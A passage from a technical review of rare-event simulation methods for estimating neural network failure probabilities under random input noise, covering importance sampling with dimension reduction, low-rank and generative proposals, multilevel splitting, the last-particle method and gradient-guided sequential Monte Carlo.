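Gradients can identify the important directions without first estimating a covariance. In *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020) replace the failure indicator with a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 around the boundary. In each round, they compute the gradient of its logarithm at the sampled inputs and take a weighted average of the gradients' outer products. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix span what they call the failure-informed subspace. They fit a Gaussian inside this subspace and draw all other components from the input model, so the importance weights depend on only a few numbers per draw. This also avoids the error of d/(2n) from estimating the mean in every coordinate.

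On flat boundaries with up to 1,000 coordinates and failure probabilities down to 10⁻¹⁰, the method's accuracy depended on neither the dimension nor p. A harder test used a steel plate whose randomly varying stiffness was described by 869 Gaussian inputs. The method estimated p at 3.57 × 10⁻⁶ with a variation of 5%, using 2,396 model runs and 675 gradients. The final subspace had three dimensions on average. Subset simulation, the engineering form of multilevel splitting, needed 16,200 runs, and its estimate varied by 21.5%.

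The last stage of Uribe and colleagues' method adds samples until the measured variation falls below 5%. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that such a stopping rule can accept a badly wrong estimate. In this case, 100 runs of subset simulation provide an independent check. They averaged 3.75 × 10⁻⁶, about 5% higher than the method's estimate.

Some models don't provide gradients. For these, Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method*, fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between known scores, and differentiate it. They use these derivatives to estimate the active subspace, the directions in which the function changes most on average. They then rotate the coordinates to match, refit the Gaussian process and repeat, reusing the same model runs. They report that using this inside Uribe and colleagues' method reduced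 the number of simulations needed on test and industrial problems. They restrict the approach to problems where dimension is not too severe an obstacle, since the Gaussian process must first learn the function in all d coordinates. It is mainly useful when a tester can only submit inputs and read off scores, because backpropagation gives the exact gradient of a neural network whose weights are available, with little more computation than a model run.

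### Low-rank mixtures

Separate failure regions call for a mixture of Gaussians, but a mixture with full covariances has even more entries to estimate. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, limit each component's covariance to

σ²I + WWᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and W has d rows but only a few columns. Each component can stretch in those few directions and has the same variance σ² in all others. With eight components and eight columns each, as in their experiments, a proposal for CIFAR-10 would have about 220,000 parameters instead of 38 million.

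They fitted these mixtures with the cross-entropy method. On a problem with four flat boundaries and 40 or 60 coordinates, the average error was at most 2.4%. On a vibrating oscillator with two types of failure and 200 coordinates, it was 0.4%. Full-covariance mixtures gave estimates more than 99% too low in all these tests.

The low-rank method did much worse on a simulated F-16 with an automatic ground-avoidance system. The 202 inputs described the initial state and sensor errors, and the aircraft could fail by hitting the ground or by stalling. Its estimates were 49% too low on average and varied widely between runs.

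The next table compares several of these results with the relative error crude Monte Carlo would have for the same number of model runs.

| Method and test | Coordinates | p | Model runs | Error | Crude Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Masri and colleagues, flat boundary, exact failures | 100 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 372,000 | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Same test, Markov chain | 100 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 4,500 | 18% | 41% |
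| Uribe and colleagues, steel plate | 869 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,396, plus 675 gradients | 5% | about 1,000% |
| Kruse and colleagues, oscillator | 200 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.1% | 19% |
| Same method, F-16 | 202 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 69,000 | 49% too low on average | 15% |

Only the steel plate has a failure probability too small for crude Monte Carlo to be practical. The method that succeeded there used gradients, which a neural network can also provide. The plate's physical model depended smoothly on its inputs.

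### Proposals built from generative networks

A generative network can represent curved or separate failure regions that a small number of Gaussians would fit poorly. Kruse and colleagues describe two examples, which they consider effective in high dimensions but computationally demanding to train. Demange-Chryst and colleagues approximate the failure distribution with a variational autoencoder, and Delecki and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates a sample by gradually removing noise.

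Importance sampling requires the density g(x) of every draw, which rules out many generators or complicates their use. A variational autoencoder first draws a short latent vector z and then draws x from a distribution that depends on z. To obtain g(x), one would have to integrate over every z that could have produced x. Averaging over a few random values of z gives an unbiased estimate of g(x), but the weight contains 1/g(x), and by Jensen's inequality the average of a reciprocal exceeds the reciprocal of the average. The resulting estimate of p is therefore too high on average. One can avoid this bias by weighting the pair (x, z) with

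f(x) r(z | x) / [g(z) g(x | z)],

where r is the encoder, the part of the network that guesses z from x. This weight gives an unbiased estimate however poor the encoder's guesses are, as long as the generator can produce every pair of a failing x and a z that r might guess for it. Inaccurate guesses do increase the variance.

A normalizing flow avoids the integral by using an invertible network T to turn a Gaussian vector u into an input x = T(u). The density at x is the Gaussian density at u divided by the absolute determinant of T's matrix of derivatives, and designers choose layers that make this determinant quick to compute.

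An exact density makes the weights correct, but they can still be very uneven. Suppose a flow trained on failing CIFAR-10 images has a divergence D from the optimal proposal of only 0.01 bits per coordinate, which is small by the standards of image generation. Over 3,072 coordinates, D is about 21 nats and exp(D) is about 1.8 billion, so the flow is worse than crude Monte Carlo for a one-in-a-million event. A flow that starts as the input model and changes only a few directions would avoid most of this error, but it again relies on a low effective dimension.

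Training also cannot reveal failure regions that are missing from the training sample. In the F-16 test, the full-covariance mixtures learned to produce stalls but no ground collisions. One of them still had the highest coverage score, which measures how many known failures have a generated sample nearby, even though its estimates were 99.8% too low. A generative network can also miss a type of failure, and realistic samples are not evidence that it has found them all.

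### Do these methods work on images?

None of these cross-entropy, projection or mixture papers reports a test on raw images. Tit and Furon ran the cross-entropy method on neural networks, but only to compare it with their attack-based proposal. The number of inputs alone does not rule out using these methods on small images, since the steel plate has more inputs than MNIST has pixels. But Uribe and colleagues attribute the plate's few important directions to physical models smoothing their inputs, and a classifier may not smooth its inputs.

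These papers do not measure the effective dimension of a trained image classifier's failures either. The phase-transition paper does contain a bound that applies to any failure set under standard Gaussian noise. If λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the optimal covariance and μ is the mean of the failing inputs, then

½ Σⱼ (λⱼ − log λⱼ − 1) + ½‖μ‖² ≤ log(1/p).

For p = 10⁻⁶ the right-hand side is 13.8. Each direction in which the variance has fallen to one half accounts for 0.097 of the 13.8, so at most 143 directions can be that narrow, even on ImageNet. The bound still allows small changes in many directions. On CIFAR-10, for example, the variance could be 0.9 in every coordinate, and a proposal that ignored this reduction would multiply exp(D) by about 3,800.

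The effective dimension can be small even when the failure boundary is curved. In the earlier example, whose boundary bends slightly away from the image in 3,071 directions, every coordinate affects failure, but the variance of failing inputs in each of those directions is about 0.994. A proposal that leaves these variances at 1 adds only 0.03 to D in total, so the effective dimension is essentially one. Bai and colleagues' experiment on one MNIST digit also suggests a simple structure, because adding up to 40 more centres to the proposal hardly changed the estimate.

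Many separate failure regions would be a more serious problem. In the earlier example of a hundred flat boundaries at 5.2, p is about 10⁻⁵ without the closer boundary at 4.75. Failing inputs have a variance of only about 1.28 in each of these hundred directions, but no single Gaussian fits them well. The best one has an exp(D) of about 17,000, compared with 100,000 for crude Monte Carlo. A mixture with a centre for each region would reduce exp(D) to about 5, but a search would first have to find all hundred regions. Bai and colleagues' week-long search on a much smaller network was incomplete.

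## Multilevel splitting: reaching a rare failure in steps

Multilevel splitting starts with ordinary draws from the input model, keeps the ones with the highest scores, and moves copies of them towards the failure set in stages. Each stage estimates a probability of perhaps one in ten, which takes few samples, and the product of these estimates is the estimate of p. The method needs no proposal density, so nobody has to find the important directions or list the failure regions beforehand.

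### A product of larger probabilities

Choose thresholds −∞ = L₀ < L₁ < … < L_K = 0 for the score. An input that reaches one threshold has also reached all the lower ones, so the sets of inputs with s(x) ≥ L_k are nested. The whole input space comes first and the failure set last. The definition of conditional probability then gives

p = P(s(X) ≥ 0) = Πₖ P(s(X) ≥ L_k | s(X) ≥ L_{k−1}).

This identity is exact for any thresholds. For the one-in-a-million event with a flat boundary at 4.75, thresholds at distances of 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 make every factor close to one tenth. Estimating each factor from 10,000 independent samples gives it a relative error of 3%.

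From the second factor on, those samples are hard to obtain because they must come from the input model conditioned on reaching the previous threshold. Drawing from the input model and discarding everything below the threshold would take as much computation as crude Monte Carlo. Splitting instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, starting from samples that have already reached the threshold.

Multilevel splitting came from physics. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) credits it to Kahn and Harris, who in 1951 published a method for estimating particle transmission. Au and Beck introduced it to structural engineering, as subset simulation, in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). According to *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities*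 (Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber, 2011), specialists in rare events overlooked Au and Beck's work because it did not mention the connection with splitting. The same 2011 paper derives the exact distribution of the estimate for an idealised version that discards only the lowest-scoring sample at each step.

### The adaptive algorithm

Nobody knows in advance which thresholds make each factor one tenth, because that would require knowing the distribution of the score. Adaptive splitting takes the thresholds from the samples. In the form that Webb and colleagues applied to neural networks, the user chooses the number of samples N, the kept fraction r, the number of moves M and a floor probability. The algorithm then runs as follows:

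1. Draw N inputs from the input model, compute their scores and set the running estimate to 1.
2. Sort the scores. The next threshold L is the score of the sample ranked rN from the top, or zero if that score is positive.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of samples that score at least L.
4. If the running estimate has fallen below the floor, stop and return zero.
5. If L is zero, stop and return the running estimate.
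6. Otherwise discard every sample below L, and draw N copies at random, with replacement, from the survivors.
7. Apply M Markov chain moves to each copy, rejecting any move that would take it below L. Then go back to step 2.

With N = 10,000 and r = 0.1, the threshold is the 1,000th-highest score, and the share in step 3 is exactly 0.1 in every round but the last. Step 6 makes about ten copies of each survivor. These copies have the right distribution but contain no more information than the 1,000 originals. Without step 7, the number of distinct inputs would fall to 100, then 10, then 1, and no score would exceed the highest in the first sample.

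Each move proposes an input x′ near the current input x, for example by adding a little noise. If x′ scores below L, the chain stays at x. Otherwise it moves to x′ with probability min(1, f(x′)/f(x)). The flow of probability from x to x′ and the flow back are then both proportional to the smaller of f(x) and f(x′). The two flows cancel, which leaves the input model conditioned on s ≥ L unchanged.

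Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015) point out in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation* that the survivors already follow this distribution, so the chains need no warm-up. The moves only have to make the copies differ from one another and from their common parent. Webb's group moved all N copies, including the first copy of each survivor, to reduce the correlation that builds up between rounds. They also adjusted each chain's step size to keep its acceptance rate near 23%.

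The algorithm needs the floor because p may be exactly zero, in which case the scores would keep rising without reaching zero and the algorithm would never stop. The running estimate can only decrease, so a run that stops at the floor would have ended below it anyway. But the zero the run returns is not an upper bound on p, because the samples may have missed a failure region.

After the threshold reaches zero, another round of copying and moving produces failing inputs distributed approximately according to the optimal proposal. Unlike importance sampling, splitting needs no formula for a density close to this distribution. Webb and colleagues suggest that developers could use these failures to train a more robust model.

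### Where the dimension comes back

Within a round, every sample has the same weight and counts as one if it reaches the next threshold and zero if it doesn't, so a few samples with enormous weights cannot dominate the estimate. The only ratio of densities is f(x′)/f(x) in the acceptance rule, which compares the same density at two nearby points. When this ratio is tiny, the chain stays where it is, so high dimension slows the chains rather than making the weights uneven.

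Suppose the input model is a standard Gaussian and each proposal adds independent normal noise with standard deviation h to every coordinate. Even without a score threshold, the average acceptance probability is about 2Φ̄(h√d/2). For h = 0.1, it is 16% on MNIST, 0.6% on CIFAR-10 and about 10⁻⁸³ on ImageNet. These figures equal the overlaps between two Gaussians whose means differ by 0.1 in every coordinate.

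A random walk can avoid this by taking smaller steps, but it then needs more of them. The best step size is about 2.4/√d, which is 0.085 for MNIST and 0.006 for ImageNet. Papaioannou and colleagues cite an earlier result that such a walk has an efficiency of about 0.331/d compared with independent draws. At that efficiency, the walk needs about 2,400 moves on MNIST, 9,300 on CIFAR-10 and 450,000 on ImageNet to produce one effectively independent input. The number of moves is proportional to d, whereas the number of samples needed for importance sampling grows exponentially with d when the error per coordinate is fixed.

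Uniform noise causes a similar problem, because a plain random walk must reject any proposal that takes even one pixel outside the permitted range.

For Gaussian noise, a different move removes the density ratio altogether:

x′ = √(1 − b²) x + b w,

where w is a fresh standard normal vector and b is a number between 0 and 1. If x is standard Gaussian, then so is x′, and the pair has the same joint distribution in either order. The chain can therefore accept every proposal that stays above the score threshold. Guyader and colleagues used this move in their experiments, and Papaioannou's group recommends it for subset simulation.

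With a flat boundary at 4.75 and b = 0.3, about 45% of moves from failing inputs stay in the failure set, whether the image has 784 numbers or 150,528. The move changes every pixel, but the component perpendicular to the boundary changes by only about 0.3. Guyader's paper calls this a "blessing of dimensionality", because a region of very small probability can still be very large. The paper reports a test problem with 20 Gaussian inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. With b fixed throughout and 20 moves per step, the errors agreed closely with the theory for perfectly independent samples.

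Au and Beck's original remedy was to propose a change to each coordinate and accept or reject it separately, so that some coordinates almost always move. Papaioannou and colleagues compared several such schemes on a linear score, with failure probabilities of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ and 500 repetitions each. For the valid schemes, the error stayed roughly level as they added inputs. Another scheme kept proposing until a change was accepted, and its acceptance rule satisfies the balance of flows only approximately. Its estimates were biased, and the bias tended to grow with the number of inputs.

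These results are encouraging, but a linear score is the easiest case, and the largest problem in the paper had 200 inputs. If a classifier's score depends on fine detail in many directions at once, a move that changes every pixel will usually lower the score, so the chain needs a smaller b and more moves.

### Variance

Suppose first that all samples are independent, both within a round and between rounds. Each factor P_k then has the relative variance of crude Monte Carlo, (1 − P_k)/(N P_k), and the relative variances of the factors approximately add up. If all K factors equal r, then K = log p / log r and

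relative variance ≈ K(1 − r)/(rN).

For r = 0.1 this is 9K/N, where K = log₁₀(1/p). The relative variance therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/p, whereas in crude Monte Carlo it grows with 1/p.

Keeping a larger share r of the samples in each round reduces the variance but requires more rounds. As r approaches 1, the relative variance approaches log(1/p)/N, which Bernard and colleagues describe as the best that splitting can achieve. For p = 10⁻⁶, this limit is 13.8/N, compared with 54/N for r = 0.1.

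If every sample moves in every round, the amount of computation grows with the number of rounds, so a fair way to compare values of r is to multiply the variance by the number of rounds. This product is proportional to (1 − r)/(r log² r), which is 1.7 at r = 0.1, 1.5 at 0.2, 1.6 at 0.3 and 10 at 0.9. This agrees with a result cited by Papaioannou's group, that values of r between 0.1 and 0.3 are about equally efficient. The best r is close to 1 only if the algorithm moves just the copies that replace discarded samples.

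### What a run costs

The first round takes N model runs. Each later round takes NM, because every move requires a new score, so the total is about (K − 1)NM. The table uses Webb and colleagues' settings for their smallest network, with 10,000 samples, a kept fraction of 0.1 and 1,000 moves per sample in each round. The errors are calculated as if the samples were independent.

| Failure probability | Model runs with splitting | Relative error | Crude Monte Carlo runs for the same error |
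|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁷ | 5.2% | 3.7 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁷ | 7.3% | 1.9 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁷ | 9.0% | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 10.4% | 9.3 × 10¹³ |

For a failure probability of one in a thousand, splitting takes more than 50 times as much computation as crude Monte Carlo. At one in a million, it reduces the computation by a factor of less than four, and correlation between the samples could easily cancel that advantage. At 10⁻¹², it reduces the computation by a factor of more than 800,000.

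The probability below which splitting takes less computation than crude Monte Carlo depends mainly on the number of moves per replacement. In *Moving Particles*, Walter (2014) derived that the version that replaces one sample at a time takes about M p (log p)² times as much computation as crude Monte Carlo, where p is the failure probability and M is the number of moves per replacement. The threshold is about 10⁻³ with 20 moves and falls to about 7 × 10⁻⁶ with 1,000.

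Subset simulation needs far fewer moves because it starts one chain at each survivor and keeps every state of the chain as a sample. With r = 0.1, each survivor supplies nine new samples, each requiring one model run, so a round takes 0.9N runs instead of 1,000N. But neighbouring states are similar, which multiplies the relative variance of each factor by 1 + γ. Here γ sums the correlations between states of the same chain, with each state counted as one if it reaches the next threshold and zero otherwise.

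The steel-plate problem in the paper by Uribe and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Its 16,200 runs of subset simulation imply about 3,000 samples per round. If these were independent, the error would be about 12.5%. The actual variation was 21.5%, so correlation roughly tripled the variance. Even so, crude Monte Carlo would need about 6 million runs for the same accuracy. If the chains for an image classifier were no more correlated than those for the steel plate, splitting would be worthwhile even for failure probabilities well above 10⁻⁶.

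### The first tests on neural networks

In 2018, Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on their small collision-detection network. Splitting found a failure for all 172 properties that could fail, including the 8 that crude Monte Carlo had missed, and estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328. Where failures were common enough for crude Monte Carlo to be reliable, the two methods' estimates agreed.

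A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for the 10¹⁰ crude draws. Splitting mainly saves time on the rarest failures, because more common ones do not need 10¹⁰ draws. At the same speed, crude Monte Carlo would make about 170 million draws in 3 seconds, enough to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with an 8% error, which is about the same as the ideal error of splitting.

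On this network, changing the number of samples from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference to the average estimate. A kept fraction of r = 0.5 biased the estimates for the rarer failures, though more moves reduced this bias. The number of moves hardly mattered at r = 0.1, probably because reaching 10⁻⁶ then takes only 6 rounds, compared with 20 at r = 0.5, so correlation has less chance to accumulate.

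The image experiments applied uniform noise of varying width to ten test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The classifiers had two hidden layers of 256 units. On MNIST, 250 moves per round gave acceptably accurate estimates, and 1,000 gave highly accurate ones. CIFAR-10, with about four times as many inputs, needed more moves for comparable accuracy, and the experiments used up to 2,000. Rarer failures also needed more moves.

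The extra moves on CIFAR-10 are consistent with chains slowing down in higher dimensions, but two datasets are too few to establish a rate. The two classifiers also differ in their weights and in the shapes of their failure sets. The smallest probabilities had no independent check, because even 5 billion crude draws per estimate were too few. The evidence for those estimates is that they settled as the number of moves increased.

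The largest model was the DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Memory limited each round to 300 samples. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with the hour-long crude Monte Carlo runs. But with 300 samples and a kept fraction of 0.1, its relative error at p = 10⁻⁴ is about 35% even if all samples are independent. Crude Monte Carlo could make about 800,000 draws in 10 minutes, for a relative error of 11%. The experiment therefore shows that splitting works on a network of this size, but not that it is more efficient than crude Monte Carlo at probabilities both methods can estimate.

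Splitting can also track a model's failure probability during training. Webb's group trained a small MNIST network to withstand worst-case changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. As training progressed, they estimated the failure probability on 50 images for three noise widths, with a floor of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. At a width of 0.1, the network was already mostly robust before this training. At 0.2 the training helped, but at 0.3 robustness began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. The training method can also certify individual images, but at widths of 0.2 and 0.3 this required more memory than their hardware had.

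### Correlated samples and misleading error bars

The formula for independent samples understates the error of any real run. Copies of the same survivor remain similar if the chains move slowly, so samples within a round are correlated. The estimates of successive factors are also correlated, because each round starts from the final samples of the previous one.

OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, the documentation of a software library for uncertainty analysis, gives two limits for the resulting error. The lower limit assumes that the factors are independent, and the upper limit assumes that they are perfectly correlated. With six factors that each have an error of 3%, these limits are 7.3% and 18%. The lower limit is often a reasonable approximation, although Papaioannou's group warns that it usually understates the true error. Repeating the whole run several times measures the error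 more directly but takes several times as much computation.

Splitting can also be biased. Papaioannou and colleagues report a bias of order 1/N, partly because the algorithm chooses its thresholds from the same samples it then counts. This bias is negligible compared with the random error, which is of order 1/√N. Webb and colleagues cite a proof that an idealised adaptive version is unbiased if the score is continuous and the sampling is perfect. They observed a larger bias with too few moves, but it came from imperfect sampling and shrank with more moves.

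### Flat scores

Splitting can advance only if some samples score higher than others. Suppose a tester sees only the predicted label and sets the score to −1 for a correct answer and 1 for an error. If fewer than a tenth of the first samples fail, the threshold is −1, every sample reaches it, and the estimated factor is 1. The next round is the same, so the running estimate never falls and never reaches the floor at which the algorithm would stop. Guyader's group names the need for a continuous score and the assumption of perfect sampling as the two main limitations of their work.

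The margin between logits avoids this problem because it varies continuously with the image. A score computed from class probabilities may not avoid it, because in single precision a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, and all images classified that confidently would tie.

Outside image classification, the score is often harder to choose. For collision avoidance, a common choice is the smallest distance between the two vehicles. Corso and colleagues describe more general scores that measure how close a simulated system came to violating a formal rule. These scores can have kinks, and variables with large numerical values can dominate them. Researchers have proposed using smooth approximations and rescaling the variables to address these problems.

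### Scores that lead to the wrong region

A continuous score can still attract the samples to the wrong place. Breitung, in *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, constructed an example with two standard normal inputs and two failure regions on opposite sides of the centre. Let t be the position along the line through both regions and v the position across it. The formulas in the paper are equivalent to the score

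s = max(−0.6 + 0.1t − 0.05v², −5 − t).

The first region begins at t = 6 and has a curved boundary. The second contains everything below t = −5. It is nearer the centre and has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, almost 800 times that of the first. But near the centre, the score rises slowly towards the first region, and it starts to rise towards the second only below t = −4.

Breitung ran subset simulation with 500 samples per round and a kept fraction of 0.1, and the samples went to the distant region. A sample on the other side survives the first threshold only if it lies below about −4.5, and the chance that any of the 500 initial samples does is about 0.2%. Once the samples have gathered around the distant region, the chains can't reach the nearer one, because the threshold excludes the wide area of low scores between them. Repeated runs would nearly always find the same distant region, and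 even a perfectly accurate estimate of that region's probability would be almost 800 times too low as an estimate of the failure probability.

Breitung concludes that engineers should not use subset simulation unless the geometry is obvious. This goes too far because nearly all the methods described so far can miss a failure region. But the example is relevant to classifiers because their score is also a maximum, taken over the wrong classes. The samples could all move toward a class whose logit is fairly high but rises slowly, and miss another class whose logit starts to rise only further out but then rises steeply.

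More samples help, but Breitung's example would need about 290,000 initial samples to expect one survivor on the nearer side. Running splitting separately for each wrong class, with that class's margin as the score, would address this cause directly. In Breitung's example, separate runs for the two parts of the maximum would find both regions. The sum of the estimated probabilities then estimates an upper bound on p, because some inputs may count for more than one class. On ImageNet this approach requires 999 runs, and it still doesn't help if one class has several separate regions.

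Splitting can handle many failure regions, even if nobody knows in advance that they exist. In the earlier example with one flat boundary at 4.75 and a hundred at 5.2, tilting to the closest point missed most of the failure probability. If the score is the largest amount by which an input exceeds any of the boundaries, splitting with 10,000 samples starts with about ten survivors in the direction of each of the hundred farther regions. OpenTURNS lists handling several failure regions among the method's advantages and the known counterexamples among its drawbacks.

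Breitung proposes searching for the highest score on each of a series of spheres around the centre, starting a new global search on each sphere instead of continuing from the last result. For a neural network, running adversarial attacks from many starting points could similarly check a splitting estimate. In the two-region example, an attack that found the failure at distance 5 would give a first-order estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The splitting estimate would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the discrepancy would show that splitting had missed a region.

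## Later estimators for image classifiers: fewer model calls, gradients and latent spaces

Most of the computation in multilevel splitting goes into Markov chain moves. Later methods reduce this computation by moving fewer samples or by using the network's gradient to make each move more effective. Others sample in a latent space learned by a second network instead of in pixel space, which can change what the resulting probability means.

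### Replacing only the lowest-scoring sample

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, adopted the variant of splitting that Guyader and colleagues had analysed, known as the last-particle method. It draws N inputs from the input model and then repeats three steps:

1. Take the lowest of the N scores as the new threshold. If it is above zero, every sample fails and the run ends.
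2. Discard the sample with that score and replace it with a copy of one of the others, chosen at random.
3. Apply t Markov chain moves to the copy, rejecting any move that does not stay above the threshold.

Only one sample moves at a time, so each step takes t model runs, compared with Nt for a round of Webb and colleagues' algorithm. Each move shrinks the current noise slightly and adds fresh noise, as recommended earlier for Gaussian noise. For uniform noise, the method draws a standard Gaussian number for each pixel and converts it to a uniform one with the Gaussian distribution function. The same moves then work on the Gaussian numbers, and no proposal can leave the permitted range. The conversion reproduces the input model exactly, so p stays the same.

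### Why the number of steps follows a Poisson law

The depth of a threshold L is defined as log(1/P(s(X) > L)). It starts at zero and equals log(1/p) at the failure boundary. If the score is continuous and an input is drawn at random, the probability of exceeding its score is uniform between 0 and 1, so its depth has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The smallest of N such depths is exponential with mean 1/N.

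The exponential distribution is memoryless, so a sample's depth beyond the current threshold is again exponential with mean 1. This holds for the N − 1 survivors, and also for the replacement if the moves have made it independent of them. Each step therefore increases the threshold's depth by an independent exponential amount with mean 1/N. The thresholds form a Poisson process, and the number of steps K needed to reach the failure set is Poisson with mean N log(1/p).

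The estimate of p is (1 − 1/N)^K. Under the Poisson law its average is exactly p, and its relative variance is

p^(−1/N) − 1.

For p = 10⁻⁶, a 10% error requires about 1,390 samples. With 50 moves per step, this takes about 960,000 model runs, roughly a hundredth of what crude Monte Carlo needs, provided 50 moves are enough.

With N = 2, the relative error at the same p exceeds 3,000%, but the number of steps, K, still gives a rough order of magnitude. At p = 10⁻¹⁵, K averages 69 with a standard deviation of 8.3, which gives the exponent of p to within about 2. Tit and colleagues use this to test whether p is below a chosen level.

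### Testing p against a chosen level

The user picks a critical level p_c and an acceptable probability α of wrongly certifying a network whose failure probability is above p_c. The Poisson law then gives a maximum number of steps m. If the threshold is still below zero after m steps, the method certifies the network for that image.

With p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and two samples, a network whose failure probability is exactly p_c reaches the failure set after 46 steps on average. It takes 64 or more steps in about 1% of runs, so m = 64 for α = 0.01. At 50 moves per step, a full run takes about 3,200 model calls. Crude Monte Carlo would need 4.6 × 10¹⁰ draws without a failure to support the same conclusion. The number of steps grows with log(1/p_c), so p_c = 10⁻³⁰ needs 167 steps.

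Because it uses only two samples, the test rejects many networks that are safe enough. At m = 64, an image has an even chance of passing only if its failure probability is about 10⁻¹⁴, well below the critical level. With 20 samples, a failure probability of about 10⁻¹¹ gives an even chance, but m rises to 512. Tit and colleagues estimate that their method takes four orders of magnitude less computation than Webb and colleagues' splitting. Much of that reduction comes from using two samples instead of a thousand, and only testing whether the failure probability is below the critical level instead of estimating it.

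*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) also uses hypothesis testing to assess a network's failure probability under perturbation. According to the paper, approximate methods can miss failing inputs and so overstate robustness.

### From aircraft networks to ImageNet

Tit and colleagues first ran the test on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that give collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. Each network had five required properties, which made 225 cases. At a critical level of 10⁻⁵⁰, the test agreed with formal verification in 210 cases and decided another 6 that the verifier had left open. In the remaining 9, it certified a network that the verifier did not. Tit and colleagues attribute these 9 to a critical level that was not low enough, meaning that the violations were even rarer than 10⁻⁵⁰. The decisions were the same in all ten runs, but they would also be the same if two samples nearly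 always missed the same region.

On MNIST, the test took about one second per image, against 6 to 9 seconds for DeepPoly, a verifier that can prove that no failing input exists within a given range but often fails to prove it when it is true. The test used two samples, 40 moves per step and a level of 10⁻³⁵. When noise could shift each pixel by up to 0.1, the test certified 85% of images and DeepPoly 22%. A gap is expected because a certificate from the test allows failing inputs as long as they are rare enough.

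The ImageNet experiments used 100 correctly classified images per network and ran on a V100 graphics processor, with 20 moves per step and a level of 10⁻¹⁵.

| Network | Largest change per pixel | Average model runs | Seconds per image | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.02 | 1,388 | 20.8 | 71% |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 1,037 | 14.5 | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 0.02 | 1,537 | 33.9 | 81% |
| ResNet50 | 0.06 | 1,160 | 25.5 | 59% |

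The number of model runs is very small for inputs of this size. Each run took 14 to 22 milliseconds because the steps must be done in sequence, which leaves most of the processor idle. The paper lists this as a limitation and offsets it by processing several images in parallel.

These experiments measure speed much better than accuracy, because a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ is too small to check by crude Monte Carlo. The Poisson law assumes that each replacement is independent of the other samples. The paper proves that the thresholds approach the ideal distribution exponentially fast as the number of moves increases, but this does not guarantee that 20 moves are enough. If the moves are too short, the replacement stays close to its parent, the threshold rises too slowly, and the test certifies networks that it should reject. With N = 2 there is only one other sample to copy, so after the first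 replacement both samples descend from the same initial input.

### A smooth path to the failure set

The last-particle method treats the network as a black box and doesn't use its gradient. Tit and Furon's attack-based method uses gradients to find the centre of its proposal distribution. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) instead uses gradients to guide the moves of a sequential Monte Carlo method, which takes a population of samples through a series of distributions by reweighting, resampling and moving them.

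Splitting is a special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Its distributions have a hard edge, with zero density below the threshold and the input model's density above it, so the gradient of the density contains no information about the way to the failure set. The 2023 method replaces the edge with a penalty

V(x) = max(−s(x), 0),

which is zero for failing inputs and equals the classifier's safety margin for the rest. The series of distributions is

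f_β(x) = f(x) exp(−βV(x)) / Z_β,

where Z_β is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. At β = 0 this is the input model, with Z₀ = 1. As β tends to infinity, it becomes the optimal proposal and Z_β tends to p. For a series 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_K,

p = P_K(s(X) ≥ 0) × Πₖ E_k[exp(−(β_{k+1} − β_k)V(X))].

Here E_k is an average under the distribution with parameter β_k, the product runs from k = 0 to K − 1, and the first factor is the share of failing inputs under the last distribution.

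At each stage, the algorithm chooses the next β, weights the samples by the exponential in the formula and multiplies the running estimate by their average weight. It keeps each sample with a probability proportional to its weight and replaces the discarded ones with copies of randomly chosen kept samples. Then it moves all the samples. Tit and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased when the series of β values is fixed in advance. In practice, the algorithm uses the current samples to choose each β so that the effective sample size stays at a fixed share of N. Tit and colleagues found that a share of 80 to 95% was a good compromise between speed and accuracy.

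### Why many small weights do not collapse

A long series of importance weights can work when a single large weight fails. In the earlier ImageNet example, using one weight to correct a total shift of 38.8 standard deviations gives a mean squared weight of about 10⁶⁵⁴.

Suppose we divide the same shift into 120 equal parts and correct them one at a time. Each part has length 0.32, so the mean squared weight at each stage is exp(0.32²), or about 1.11, and the effective sample size is 90% of N. With independent samples at every stage, the relative variances add up to about 13/N, so about 1,300 samples per stage give a 10% error.

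This works only because the method resamples and moves the samples between stages. Resampling makes the weights equal again, so a sample with a large weight at one stage becomes several copies instead of carrying that weight into the next stage. The moves then separate the copies. Without these steps, the 120 small weights of each draw would multiply to exactly the original large weight, and the estimate would collapse as before. The difficulty therefore shifts from the weights to the moves, as in splitting.

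### Langevin and Hamiltonian moves

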